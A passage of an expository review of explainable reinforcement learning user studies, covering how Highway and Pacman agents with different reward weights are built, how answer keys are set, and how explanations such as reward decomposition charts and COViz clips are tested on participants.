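# Measuring whether users can predict how two trained agents differ in their preferences

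## Agents with different priorities and the question put to participants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer writes a rule that adds points for some outcomes and subtracts them for others, rather than showing the agent how to do the task. Over many practice runs, the agent settles into behaviour that collects as many points as it can. Because the designer chooses how much each outcome is worth, two agents can learn the same task but behave differently. For example, one simulated car may keep to the right-hand lane while another speeds.

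Explainable reinforcement learning tries to help people understand an agent's habits, using charts, video clips or written descriptions of what the agent does and why. A few user studies in this field test whether participants, mostly laypeople recruited online, can tell what an agent prioritises after seeing an explanation of it. Researchers at the Technion in Israel, the University of Augsburg in Germany and the University of Southampton in England ran the main studies, some jointly.

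### A driving agent and its rewards

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Highway, a simulated four-lane road where the agent drives a green car among blue ones. A *state* is the situation on the road at one moment, which the agent receives as an array of 25 numbers. An *action* is what the agent can do next, and Highway has five: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or continue as before. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(s) = a$.

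After every action the traffic moves on and the agent receives a reward, which has several parts. Each separate thing that earns or costs the agent points is a *reward component*. On Highway the agent can earn points for changing lanes, for driving fast and for being in the right-most lane, and it loses points for crashing, which also ends the run. The *reward weighting* is the set of numbers that fixes how much each component counts in training. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the amounts of each component at time $t$ and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights, the reward at that moment is

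$$R_t = w_1 r_{1,t} + w_2 r_{2,t} + \dots + w_n r_{n,t}$$

An agent that looked only at the next reward would drive badly, since a burst of speed earns points now and may cause a crash a few seconds later. Training therefore aims at reward summed over time. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent expects from taking that action in the current state and following its policy afterwards:

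$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might happen next, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In each state the trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Septon and colleagues explained this to their participants without symbols, saying that the agent predicts its future total score, counting the points for the current action and all later ones, and picks the action with the highest prediction.

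Because the reward is a sum, the Q-value is also a sum, with one part from speed, another from lane changes, and so on. Some of the explanations in these studies show participants those parts.

### Why different weights produce different driving

Suppose the green car comes up behind a slower one in a middle lane and can either overtake on the left or pull over to the right. Suppose also that overtaking would bring 6 units of fast driving and 1 unit of right-lane driving over the rest of the run, that pulling over would bring 2 and 6, and that neither risks a crash. An agent with a weight of 3 on speed and 1 on the right lane values overtaking at 3×6 + 1×1 = 19 and pulling over at 3×2 + 1×6 = 12, so it overtakes. With the two weights swapped, the totals are 9 and 20, so the agent pulls over. Each agent chooses correctly given its own weights. Doubling every weight would double every total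 and leave both choices unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish preference-based differences between agents, which come from different priorities, from ability-based ones, in which one agent is better trained. In their example, a car has to merge into a lane occupied by another car. Both agents complete the merge, but the safety-oriented one slows down and merges behind the other car, while the speed-oriented one accelerates and merges in front.

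To separate differences in preference from differences in skill, Gajcin and colleagues start from disagreement states, in which two agents would choose different actions, and let each agent drive on for a fixed number of steps. They count a disagreement as preference-based only if both agents are confident in their choices, assign similar values to the starting state, and assign similar values to the states they each end up in. If one agent rates its own final state much lower than the other rates its own, the disagreement more likely comes from a lack of skill. This distinction matters when testing whether people understand agents' priorities, because a car that weaves because it learned badly gives an observer little evidence about how it weighs its goals.

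Highway suits such tests because it has no destination. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* that the reward depends only on how an agent drives, so no single way of driving is correct, and agents can drive very differently and still all be reasonable.

Research on automated driving still uses weighted sums. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) draws new weights for each simulated car at the start of every run and gives them to the policy as input, so that one policy can drive cautiously or aggressively. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), racing agents became noticeably more aggressive when the reward's weight on collisions was lowered from the default of 0.5 to almost zero and its weight on overtaking was raised from 0.5 to 2.7.

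Changing the reward weights does not always change how a car drives, however. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), cars with a low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but among cars with a weight above 0.25 the difference disappeared. Whether a difference shows also depends on the situation. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car alone on a motorway, which will keep its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars. A claim about an *agent preference*, meaning the order in which a trained agent prioritises its reward components, can therefore be based on either the weights the designers set or the behaviour that training produced. Because the two can differ, the claim is clear only if it states which one it relies on.

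### Who needs to know

Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly before a turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of efficiency will expect this, but other passengers may be frightened. Passengers can understand the trade-offs well enough without knowing the equation or the numbers in it. It therefore makes sense for a study to ask people for the order of an agent's priorities and not their exact weights.

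Other users have to choose between agents before they ride with any of them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with several goals at once, allows for this choice. When nobody can specify in advance how the user weighs those goals, the algorithm produces a set of policies and somebody picks one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) treats help with that selection as a separate step, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "decision support" for the case in which the people affected choose the policy directly. Both arrangements are of little use to a person who cannot tell the policies apart.

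Developers have a different reason to examine an agent's behaviour, which they do not set directly when they set the weights. A reward function specifies an agent's goals only indirectly, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) put it in *GANterfactual-RL*, and the strategy that emerges may surprise people even when it is optimal for that reward. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, group developers' reasons under debugging: checking before release that an agent behaves as intended, and finding out after a fault why it acted as it did.

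### Prediction as a test of understanding

To test whether an explanation helps any of these people, researchers need questions with known answers. For a program that labels photographs, they can use a set of correctly labelled photographs, but reinforcement learning agents have no ready-made equivalent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) solve this by training several agents in one environment, each with its own reward function. They show participants an explanation of one agent's decisions and ask which goal that agent was pursuing. The reward function used in training determines the correct answer. The Technion and Augsburg experiments use the same method but ask other kinds of questions, such as whether a car prioritises speed or the right-hand lane.

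The underlying idea is older than these studies. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a test called forward simulation, which checks whether a person given an explanation and an input can predict what the model will do. They recommended it as one of the simplified tasks that laypeople can do when experts are scarce or expensive. The property it tests is now usually called simulatability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

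Participants are asked to predict what the agent will do rather than describe it, partly because a prediction is either right or wrong and takes seconds to score. More importantly, prediction can test understanding beyond what the participant has seen. Someone who understands a car's priorities can say what it will do on a road that didn't appear in the clips they watched, rather than just repeat what happened in them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the criterion similarly, as helping people anticipate behaviour on new or modified inputs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommend prediction tasks as a quick way to examine a person's *mental model*, the psychological term for their working understanding of a system.

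Participants who name an agent's priorities are predicting the cause of its behaviour rather than its next action. Towers and colleagues defend this choice of question because agents learn to maximise reward over a whole run, which may last for hundreds or thousands of actions, rather than to maximise their next action. This is reasonable, but a score on priorities alone does not test whether participants can use that knowledge to predict behaviour. Huang and colleagues hold that people who understand what a car is optimising can anticipate its behaviour in new situations, yet a participant might correctly rank speed above lane-keeping and still fail to foresee a particular overtaking manoeuvre. The user study in *RACCER* (2023) tests both abilities. It asked participants to predict actions in test states without the explanations in front of them, and separately assessed their understanding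 of each agent's preferences.

Prediction tests also have weaknesses. Some questions are easy to guess. Others are answered by the explanation itself, and Gyevnar and Towers observe that such questions no longer measure anything. For example, participants should not be asked to predict an agent's next action after reading a text that names it. Prediction also captures only one side of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite older research in which people who drew good diagrams of a system did not predict it any better, and operators ran a simulated industrial process well despite limited or even mistaken ideas of how it worked. They advise using more than one kind of test.

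### Scores, ratings and comparison groups

An *objective score* counts the answers that match the key. A *self-report* records what participants think of their own understanding or of the explanation, usually as a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Hoffman and colleagues, whose questionnaire several of these studies adapt, define satisfaction with an explanation as how well users feel they understand the system. They warn that people sometimes overestimate their understanding of complex systems. Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings reveal users' opinions but cannot by themselves establish that an explanation works, partly because question wording and the make-up of the sample can change the ratings. They would still collect both objective scores and self-reports, because someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

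Scores also need a basis for comparison. In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one type of explanation and the researchers compare groups, ideally after random assignment, as in *CausalXRL* (2026). Participants cannot carry over what they learned from one explanation to another, but, as Amitai and colleagues note, differences between people make the scores more variable, and participants cannot say which explanation they prefer because they have seen only one.

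In a *within-subjects* design, every participant sees all the types of explanation, so the same person can compare them directly. Practice with an early explanation can raise the score on a later one, so *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) varied the order of the methods across participants.

In a *control condition*, some participants see the same agents and answer the same questions without the explanation under test. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the control group saw only the game states and the agent's chosen actions. Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a baseline for every study, to check whether unaided participants score near *chance level* (the score expected from guessing) or lean towards certain answers. For example, someone who assumes that every car puts safety first will get some questions right without learning anything from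 the explanation.

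## How the agents are made and what counts as the right answer

To make agents with known priorities, researchers choose the reward components, weight each one, train one agent per set of weights and check that the agents behave differently. They then write an answer key for marking participants' answers. The key can be based on the weights or on the agents' behaviour, which sometimes give different answers.

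### Four driving agents

Septon and colleagues tried several sets of weights on Highway until the cars drove in clearly different ways. They settled on four agents:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane | Crash | Order of priorities by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 | right lane, lane changes, speed |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 | speed, lane changes, right lane |
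| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 | lane changes, right lane, speed |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 | −3 | right lane only |

Each agent practised for 2,000 runs of up to 80 steps. It learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and estimates the Q-value of every action. The network had three separate outputs, one for each positive component, so that the researchers could show participants the parts of a Q-value. To check that the split did not harm learning, they also trained a split network and an ordinary one with equal weights of 5 on all three components. Their average rewards were 39 and 38, respectively.

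The answer key for Highway is based on the size of the weights. Amitai and colleagues gave the first three sets of weights to their own agents, which they call Agents 1, 2 and 3.

The crash penalty shows why a weight is a poor measure of importance even here. The penalty is less than half the 8 points the Good Citizen earns for one step in the right-most lane. Most of the deterrent is the points lost because a crash ends the run. A car that crashes on step 10 loses whatever it could have earned in the other 70 steps, and that loss does not appear in the table.

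### Why weights cannot be compared between agents

Only the relative sizes of an agent's weights matter, so the weights of 15 for Basic and 8 for the Good Citizen on the right-most lane don't show that Basic values the lane nearly twice as much. Doubling all of the Good Citizen's weights, including the crash penalty, would raise its right-lane weight to 16, above Basic's, without changing its best way to drive. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general result that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal in any environment.

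Comparing the agents' weights requires a common reference, such as each component's share of an agent's total positive weight. The right lane accounts for 8 of the Good Citizen's 12 positive points, 5 of Dazed and Confused's 14, and all 15 of Basic's. All four agents have a crash penalty of −3, but its size is a quarter of the Good Citizen's positive total and a fifth of Basic's.

Shares can mislead too, because some rewards have no effect on the best behaviour. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

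$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 in the rightmost lane and 0 elsewhere. The car then gains almost 10 points for entering the lane, loses a little for each step it stays, and loses 10 when it leaves. Over a long run these amounts cancel out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the total for every policy starting in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Someone reading the reward table would see a large bonus for entering the right lane, but it would give the car no extra reason to go there.

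Both rules describe an agent that always takes the best action. Some agents choose partly at random, favouring better actions, and a larger scale makes their choices less random, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Scale can also affect how well a neural network learns. Doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the size of the updates to its lower layers, according to a calculation in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). A car trained with weights of 3, 1 and 8 has the same ideal policy as one trained with weights of 30, 10 and 80, but the two may learn different policies.

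### Components that overlap

A car that starts in another lane cannot reach the right-most lane without changing lanes, so two of the Highway components are correlated. A simple calculation shows how this can hide an agent's priorities. Suppose a lane change takes one step, the car earns the right-lane reward whenever it ends a step in that lane, and speed, traffic and discounting play no part. Let $w_L$ be the weight on changing lanes and $w_R$ the weight on the right lane. Over two steps, a car that stays in the right lane earns $2w_R$. A car that moves out and comes back earns $2w_L + w_R$. Weaving therefore pays whenever

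$$2w_L > w_R$$

For the Good Citizen, 6 is less than 8, so it should stay where it is. For Dazed and Confused, 16 is more than 5, so it should weave. If the Good Citizen had a weight of 5 on lane changes instead of 3, the order of its weights and the key would stay the same. But 10 is more than 8, so its best policy would be to weave in and out of the lane it supposedly values most.

The Good Citizen's second and third priorities are also hard to see. Once in the right lane, it has little reason to change lanes again, but it can still earn points for speed when the road ahead is clear. Someone who watches it speed up and rarely change lanes could reasonably conclude that it puts speed above lane changes, but this is wrong because lane changes have a weight of 3 and speed has a weight of 1. Basic poses the opposite problem, since it earns nothing for changing lanes but may have to cross three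 lanes at the start of a run.

Amitai and colleagues call Agent 1, which has the Good Citizen's weights, a tricky agent because of this correlation. They describe changing lanes as its first preference and the right-most lane as its second, but their table gives changing lanes a weight of 3 and the right lane a weight of 8. This may be a wording error. If the scoring followed the description instead of the table, participants who had worked out the weights correctly lost a mark.

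### Weights and priorities in Pacman

In the second experiment by Septon and colleagues, agents played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man (Pacman). The player moves through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the four power pills briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them too. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the points as 10 for a normal pill, 50 for a power pill, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for ghosts eaten one after another. Septon and colleagues divided these by ten, added a penalty of 10 for dying, and then multiplied each reward by a weight. The table gives the weights and the resulting reward per event, both in the order normal pill, power pill, blue ghost, dying.

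| Agent | Weights | Weighted reward per event | Order of priorities in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 5, 20 to 160, −10 | normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 5, 0.2 to 1.6, −0.1 | power pills, then normal pills and blue ghosts equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1, 0.1, 10, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.5, 200 to 1,600, −0.1 | blue ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

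The answer key does not match the order of rewards per event for any of these agents, and for the Normal Pill agent it is the exact reverse. Septon and colleagues explain that the value of a single reward does not correspond directly to a preference in this game, so they set the order after observing each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. The Pacman key is therefore based on trained agents, whereas the Highway key is based on reward weights.

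Take the Blue Ghost agent. Its weights on the two kinds of pill are equal, and a power pill earns it five times as much as a normal one (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, against 0.1 × 1 = 0.1). Yet normal pills come above power pills in the key. The reason is supply. All four power pills together are worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, and 20 normal pills are worth the same. The maze has far more than 20 normal pills, so over a whole level they bring in more. In general, the part of a Q-value that comes from one component is roughly

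$$\text{weight} \times \text{reward per event} \times \text{expected number of events}$$

with later events counting for less.

The number of events depends on the agent as well as the maze. A player can eat four ghosts after each power pill, or 16 in the first level, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020). For the Normal Pill agent, these would be worth 4 × (20 + 40 + 80 + 160) = 1,200 points. A level has only about 400 positions that Pacman can occupy, so its normal pills, at one point each, cannot total 1,200 points. Normal pills can rank first only if the agent expects to catch few of the ghosts. The answer key for this agent therefore reflects its skill at catching ghosts as well as its rewards.

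Components overlap in Pacman too. The Blue Ghost agent can't eat ghosts until it has eaten a power pill, so it has a strong reason to head for power pills, even though the key ranks them last. An agent "cares more" about one thing than another can mean that the thing makes up more of its expected score, or that the agent would choose it if one of each were equally close. The Blue Ghost agent cares more about normal pills than power pills in the first sense, but in the second sense it cares more about power pills, because each one is worth more than a normal pill and makes the ghosts edible.

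### When training falls short of the reward

An answer key based on reward weights assumes that the agent learned to pursue its reward. Two experiments from Augsburg give reason to doubt this. Huber and colleagues trained an agent on the standard Pacman rewards and describe it as focused on blue ghosts. Septon and colleagues found that the Normal Pill agent focused very strongly on normal pills, although it had the same rewards in the same proportions, plus the penalty for dying. Both agents trained for 5 million steps with versions of DQN. It is unclear why they behaved differently. The penalty may have made chasing ghosts less attractive, but the two agents also had different networks and different available actions.

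Another possible cause is the way training code handles large rewards. The original DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for many games. In Ms. Pac-Man, this makes a ghost and a pellet worth the same to the learner. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017) reports that agents trained this way show little interest in attacking ghosts. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* compared two agents. The one trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the one trained on the full rewards, with a method for handling their size, hunted ghosts.

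Clipping would also help explain why Septon and colleagues found only a small difference between the Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for blue ghosts and for normal pills. The first ghost is worth 200 points and a pill 0.1, so the Q-values could be close only if the agent expected to eat about 2,000 pills for every ghost, which seems unlikely for an agent whose first priority is ghosts. Either its estimates were very inaccurate or the rewards had changed before they reached the learner.

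In cases like these, the preference-based differences that Gajcin and colleagues describe are hard to distinguish from ability-based ones, which come from unequal skill. A study of preferences has to separate the two, or its scores will be impossible to interpret. If a car with a high weight on the right lane stays in the middle because it never learned to merge, a participant who says it doesn't care about the right lane has described its behavior accurately but is marked wrong.

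The number of times two agents choose different actions does not show whether their preferences differ. In their lane-merging task, Gajcin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same reward for the same 100,000 steps, and both agents in each pair became nearly optimal. Over 1,000 runs, the pairs still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times, depending on the reward weights. Agents with different weights disagreed with a cautious baseline agent between 1,490 and 2,779 times, a similar range. Pairs in which one agent had a tenth of the training disagreed between 2,001 and 3,000 times. Their filter for preference-based disagreements correctly found none in the same-reward pairs or the pairs with unequal training.

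The same experiment shows that a small weight can determine an agent's strategy. The reward had five weighted components: distance from the goal lane, distance to the other car, changes in speed, changes in heading, and progress along the road. Gajcin and colleagues fixed the first four weights at 5, 10, 20 and 50, which also gave them a common reference for comparing agents, and changed only the weight on progress. With a weight of 0 (the baseline agent) or 1, the agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. With a weight of 2 or more, it sped up and merged in front. Progress still had the smallest of the five weights, so an answer key that ranked the components by weight would be the same for the cautious agent and the aggressive one.

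Competence is harder to check on Highway because no single way of driving is correct. One could score every agent's driving under every agent's reward function. A competent Good Citizen, for example, should score at least as high under its own reward function as any other agent scores under that function. Each comparison uses only one reward function, so differences in scale between the functions would not matter.

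Researchers can also avoid part of the problem by measuring what the agents do. Huber and colleagues used two keys for their three Pacman agents. One came from the reward function and named the object that each agent focused on. For the other, they recorded average scores and survival times over 50 games, and used these to decide which agent was the better choice for earning points or for staying alive:

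| Agent | Reward in training | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | standard game rewards | 2,035.6 | 708.36 |
| Power pill | positive reward for power pills only | 1,488 | 696.4 |
| Fear-ghosts | 1 for every step without dying to a ghost | 944.4 | 6,490.16 |

The fear-ghosts agent survived about nine times as long as the others but had the lowest score. The other two survived for such similar times that Huber and colleagues left that comparison out of the marking. An answer key based on measurements like these stays correct even if an agent is badly trained, because it doesn't depend on what the agent was supposed to learn.

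### Agents with separate goals

Agents can also have different goals rather than different weights on the same components. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used two agents in a simplified Pacman maze with one ghost and one power pill. HUNT won by eating the ghost and got no reward for food, while EAT won by eating all the food and got no reward for the ghost. Participants had to guess which agent an explanation described.

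Towers and colleagues used four goals in the full game. Eat Dots gave the agent 1 point for each dot. Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts gave it 1 point for each energy pill (another name for a power pill) and 1 for each blue ghost. Survive gave it 0.5 points for every step alive. Lose a Life deducted 0.5 points for every step alive, so the agent's best strategy was to die as quickly as possible. They wanted goals that were easy to understand, produced visibly different behaviour, and ranged from intuitive to counterintuitive. They included Lose a Life to test whether people can recognise a goal that makes no sense to a human player, because a faulty agent may pursue one.

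Giving each agent one named goal makes the answer key simpler. Nobody has to decide whether 20 low-value pills matter more than four high-value ones, and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the answer. The goals also differ more than the priorities of two cars that both earn points for speed and lane position, so success at this task is weaker evidence that people could tell apart two agents that differ only in how they balance the same reward components.

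Agents with different goals can behave similarly. An agent that eats dots has to avoid ghosts to keep eating, so it looks much like one that is trying to survive. An agent trying to survive may eat energy pills for protection, while another eats them for points. Towers and colleagues also saw their agents occasionally make moves that served their goals poorly. They suggest that stronger algorithms and longer training, for example 200 million steps instead of their 10 million, might reduce this problem.

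Lose a Life also allowed a shortcut. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who saw an explanation that displayed the agent's expected rewards could identify it from the minus sign without understanding its behaviour. The designers could have avoided this by paying the agent 1 point when it lost a life and nothing before then. Suppose the run ends at step $T$, when the agent dies. The original reward adds up to

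$$-0.5\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} + \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{T}$$

The first term on the right is a constant and the second is a positive multiple of $\gamma^{T}$. The single point for dying is also worth a positive multiple of $\gamma^{T}$ at the start of the run. The best policy in both versions is therefore to die as soon as possible, but with the single point for dying, the expected rewards would be positive like those of the other three agents.

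## The explanations participants are given

Participants see an explanation that a program makes from the trained agent, and they have to work out the agent's priorities from it without seeing the reward weights or the answer key. Depending on the study, the explanation may be a bar chart, a video clip, an altered picture or a sentence.

### Reward decomposition

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show the reasons for a choice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. Its Q-values show that it expected more reward from swerving, but not whether it swerved to head for the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

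*Reward decomposition* shows the parts of the Q-value. Each of the separate outputs of the agent's network, called a head, estimates the future reward $Q_c(s,a)$ from one component $c$. The agent adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

The explanation is a chart with one bar for each $Q_c$. The agent has already calculated these numbers to choose an action, so the chart needs no further computation.

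Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one and can either overtake on the left or slow down. Its three heads give these invented values:

| Reward component | Overtake | Slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Lane changes | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Right-most lane | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| Total | 41 | 35 | +6 |

The car overtakes because 41 is more than 35, and overtaking has the higher total because of speed. The right lane cannot be the reason, since its bar is slightly lower for overtaking. But that bar is the tallest for both actions, so a participant who compares heights will put the right lane first. The height of a bar shows how much future reward the agent expects from a component. To see how far the component favoured one action over the other, a participant has to compare its bars for the two actions.

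Neither reading gives the weights, because a bar also depends on how often the agent expects to earn the reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also chart the differences directly. When there are many components, they find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, speed is enough on its own, since its advantage of 6 exceeds the disadvantage of 1. They tried the method on a simulated lunar lander, whose designers had added small rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad to guide its training. These extra rewards determined the agent's choices even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. So the bars can show priorities that the designers did not intend.

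Septon and colleagues placed the bars under a still image of the road or the maze. Highway participants saw three bars for each of the five actions, so they could compare the bars' heights and see how they differed between actions. Pacman participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the game's nine actions duplicate one another. They could compare the heights of those bars but couldn't compare them with another action's.

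The Highway chart also had no bar for crashing. A risky action could show up only indirectly, through lower bars for the other components.

### How training affects the bars

The bars are accurate forecasts only if training teaches each head what the agent will really do next. After each action, training moves a head's estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. Two methods calculate that target differently:

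$$\text{separate heads:}\quad r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

$$\text{joint choice:}\quad r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}), \quad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

The first method, introduced in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, trains each head as if the agent will pursue only that head's component from now on. The heads' estimates can therefore include rewards that the agent could never collect together, so their sum is generally not the true Q-value. The second method trains each head using the action that the whole agent would take. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this method reaches the correct value for every component when the agent stores its values in a table.

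They also showed that separate heads can make an agent fail badly. In a small grid world, an agent could collect gold worth 10 points or treasure worth 15, and taking the treasure ended the run. The agent with separate heads stood just below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold head's estimate still included the gold it could collect later, and its treasure head's estimate still included the treasure, so waiting had a higher total value than taking the treasure.

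Septon and colleagues describe updating each head individually, a practice Juozapaitis and colleagues warn about. To check that the split network drove as well as an ordinary one, Septon and colleagues compared total rewards, which does not test whether the bars were accurate.

A calculation shows how this could affect the Good Citizen, which has weights of 8 on the right lane, 3 on lane changes and 1 on speed. Suppose it keeps driving fast in an empty right lane, a lane change takes one step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A reward of 1 on every step then totals $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, or 9 if it starts one step later.

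| Reward component | Bar with separate heads | What the car will earn |
|---|---|---|
| Right-most lane | 8 × 10 = 80 | 80 |
| Lane changes | 3 × 9 = 27 | 0 |
| Speed | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10 |

The lane-change head gives 27 because its estimate is calculated as if the car will start weaving on the next step and never stop, which it won't. With accurate bars, a participant would rank speed above lane changes and lose a mark, since the Highway answer key follows the weights. The inaccurate bars are in the same order as the key. Real traffic is messier than this, and the trained heads may have behaved differently, but a flaw in training could in principle have made the bars more useful for the test.

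### COViz

COViz, the method of Amitai and colleagues, shows what happens on the road when the agent takes a different action. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, describe an earlier version under the name "contrastive highlights". The program needs a trained agent and a simulator that can save a moment and return to it. At every step of a run, it does the following:

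1. It saves the current state and finds the agent's best and second-best actions.
2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for $k$ further steps.
3. It stores that path, returns to the saved state, and continues the run with the best action.

Amitai and colleagues set $k$ to 7 and ran 200 simulations of each agent. The two paths don't have time to separate if there are too few steps, but if there are too many, later events on the road matter more than the action under study.

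Participants watched both paths in one clip. The green car follows the path the agent chose, while a red rectangle starts around the car and moves away along the other path. Each participant saw four such scenarios per agent.

Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, although the program can also use the worst action or one that the user picks. The second-best action seems a sensible choice for a test of priorities because it is more likely than the worst action to involve a trade-off. The worst action will often lead to a crash, which all the agents avoid, so it would do little to distinguish them.

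The method's weakness is that it forces only one action. Suppose the Good Citizen is in the right lane and the program makes it move left. It follows its own policy again on the next step and moves straight back. Two steps after the forced move, both cars are in the right lane at about the same speed, and their paths are nearly identical from then on. Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried selecting states by the gap between Q-values. The agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original path that the clips showed almost no difference.

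The return to the right lane is an ambiguous clue to an agent's preferences. The Good Citizen moves back because it values the right lane, whereas Dazed and Confused might move back because every lane change earns it points, so a viewer could not tell the two agents apart from that clip. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work. That would keep the paths apart for longer, but the red rectangle would then show driving that the agent would be less likely to choose on its own.

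Even when the paths separate clearly, they usually differ in more than one way. A car that pulls out to overtake changes lanes, gains speed and leaves the right lane within the same few seconds. Participants cannot tell from one clip which of these the agent was trying to achieve, so they have to compare several clips and look for the outcome that the agent keeps choosing.

### Bars and clips together

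Amitai and colleagues also tested a combined display, with the COViz clip beside a reward decomposition chart for the same state. They say the clip addresses "what if?" questions and the bars address "why?" questions. In the overtaking example, the clip would show the green car passing the slower one while the red rectangle drops back behind it, and the bars would show that speed was the deciding factor.

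The combined display may have had a second advantage. According to the description of the displays, its chart showed the value of each component for both actions, while the chart on its own showed them only for the chosen action. If so, participants with the combined display had extra bars as well as a clip. In the overtaking example, someone who sees only the bars for overtaking (12, 9 and 20) will probably answer "right lane", but someone who also sees the bars for slowing down (6, 8 and 21) can work out that speed decided the choice. A better score with the combined display could therefore come from the extra bars rather than the clip. Testing a group with both sets of bars and no clip would show which was responsible.

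### Policy summaries and altered game frames

A *policy summary* is a set of clips from an agent's recorded play. Septon and colleagues showed eight clips per agent on Highway and five in Pacman, each covering the 10 states before and after a chosen moment. They chose these moments either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects states where the choice of action matters most to the agent. Because bars change from state to state and take time to read, participants who saw them got a still image of the same moment instead of a clip, and so did not see the movement before and after it.

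Participants infer an agent's preferences from its behavior in the clips. The instructions for the Pacman study gave the example of a clip in which Pacman goes straight to a power pill and turns back, and explained that this suggests an interest in the power pill. Clips like this show what an agent does over several seconds, but not which alternatives it rejected. The same clip would also fit an agent that eats power pills only so that it can chase ghosts.

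GANterfactual-RL, from Huber and colleagues, changes the situation rather than the action. It takes a game frame and an action the agent didn't choose there, and generates a similar frame meant to make the agent choose that action. To train it, Huber and colleagues recorded frames with the action the agent chose in each. They made one move in five random to get more varied situations, but left those frames out of the data. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames for each action.

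The method treats all the frames in which the agent goes left as one category of image, all those in which it goes right as another, and so on. A generator network learns to convert a frame from one category to another, much as similar networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. Training rewards it for three things:

- The new frame should look like a real one from the game.
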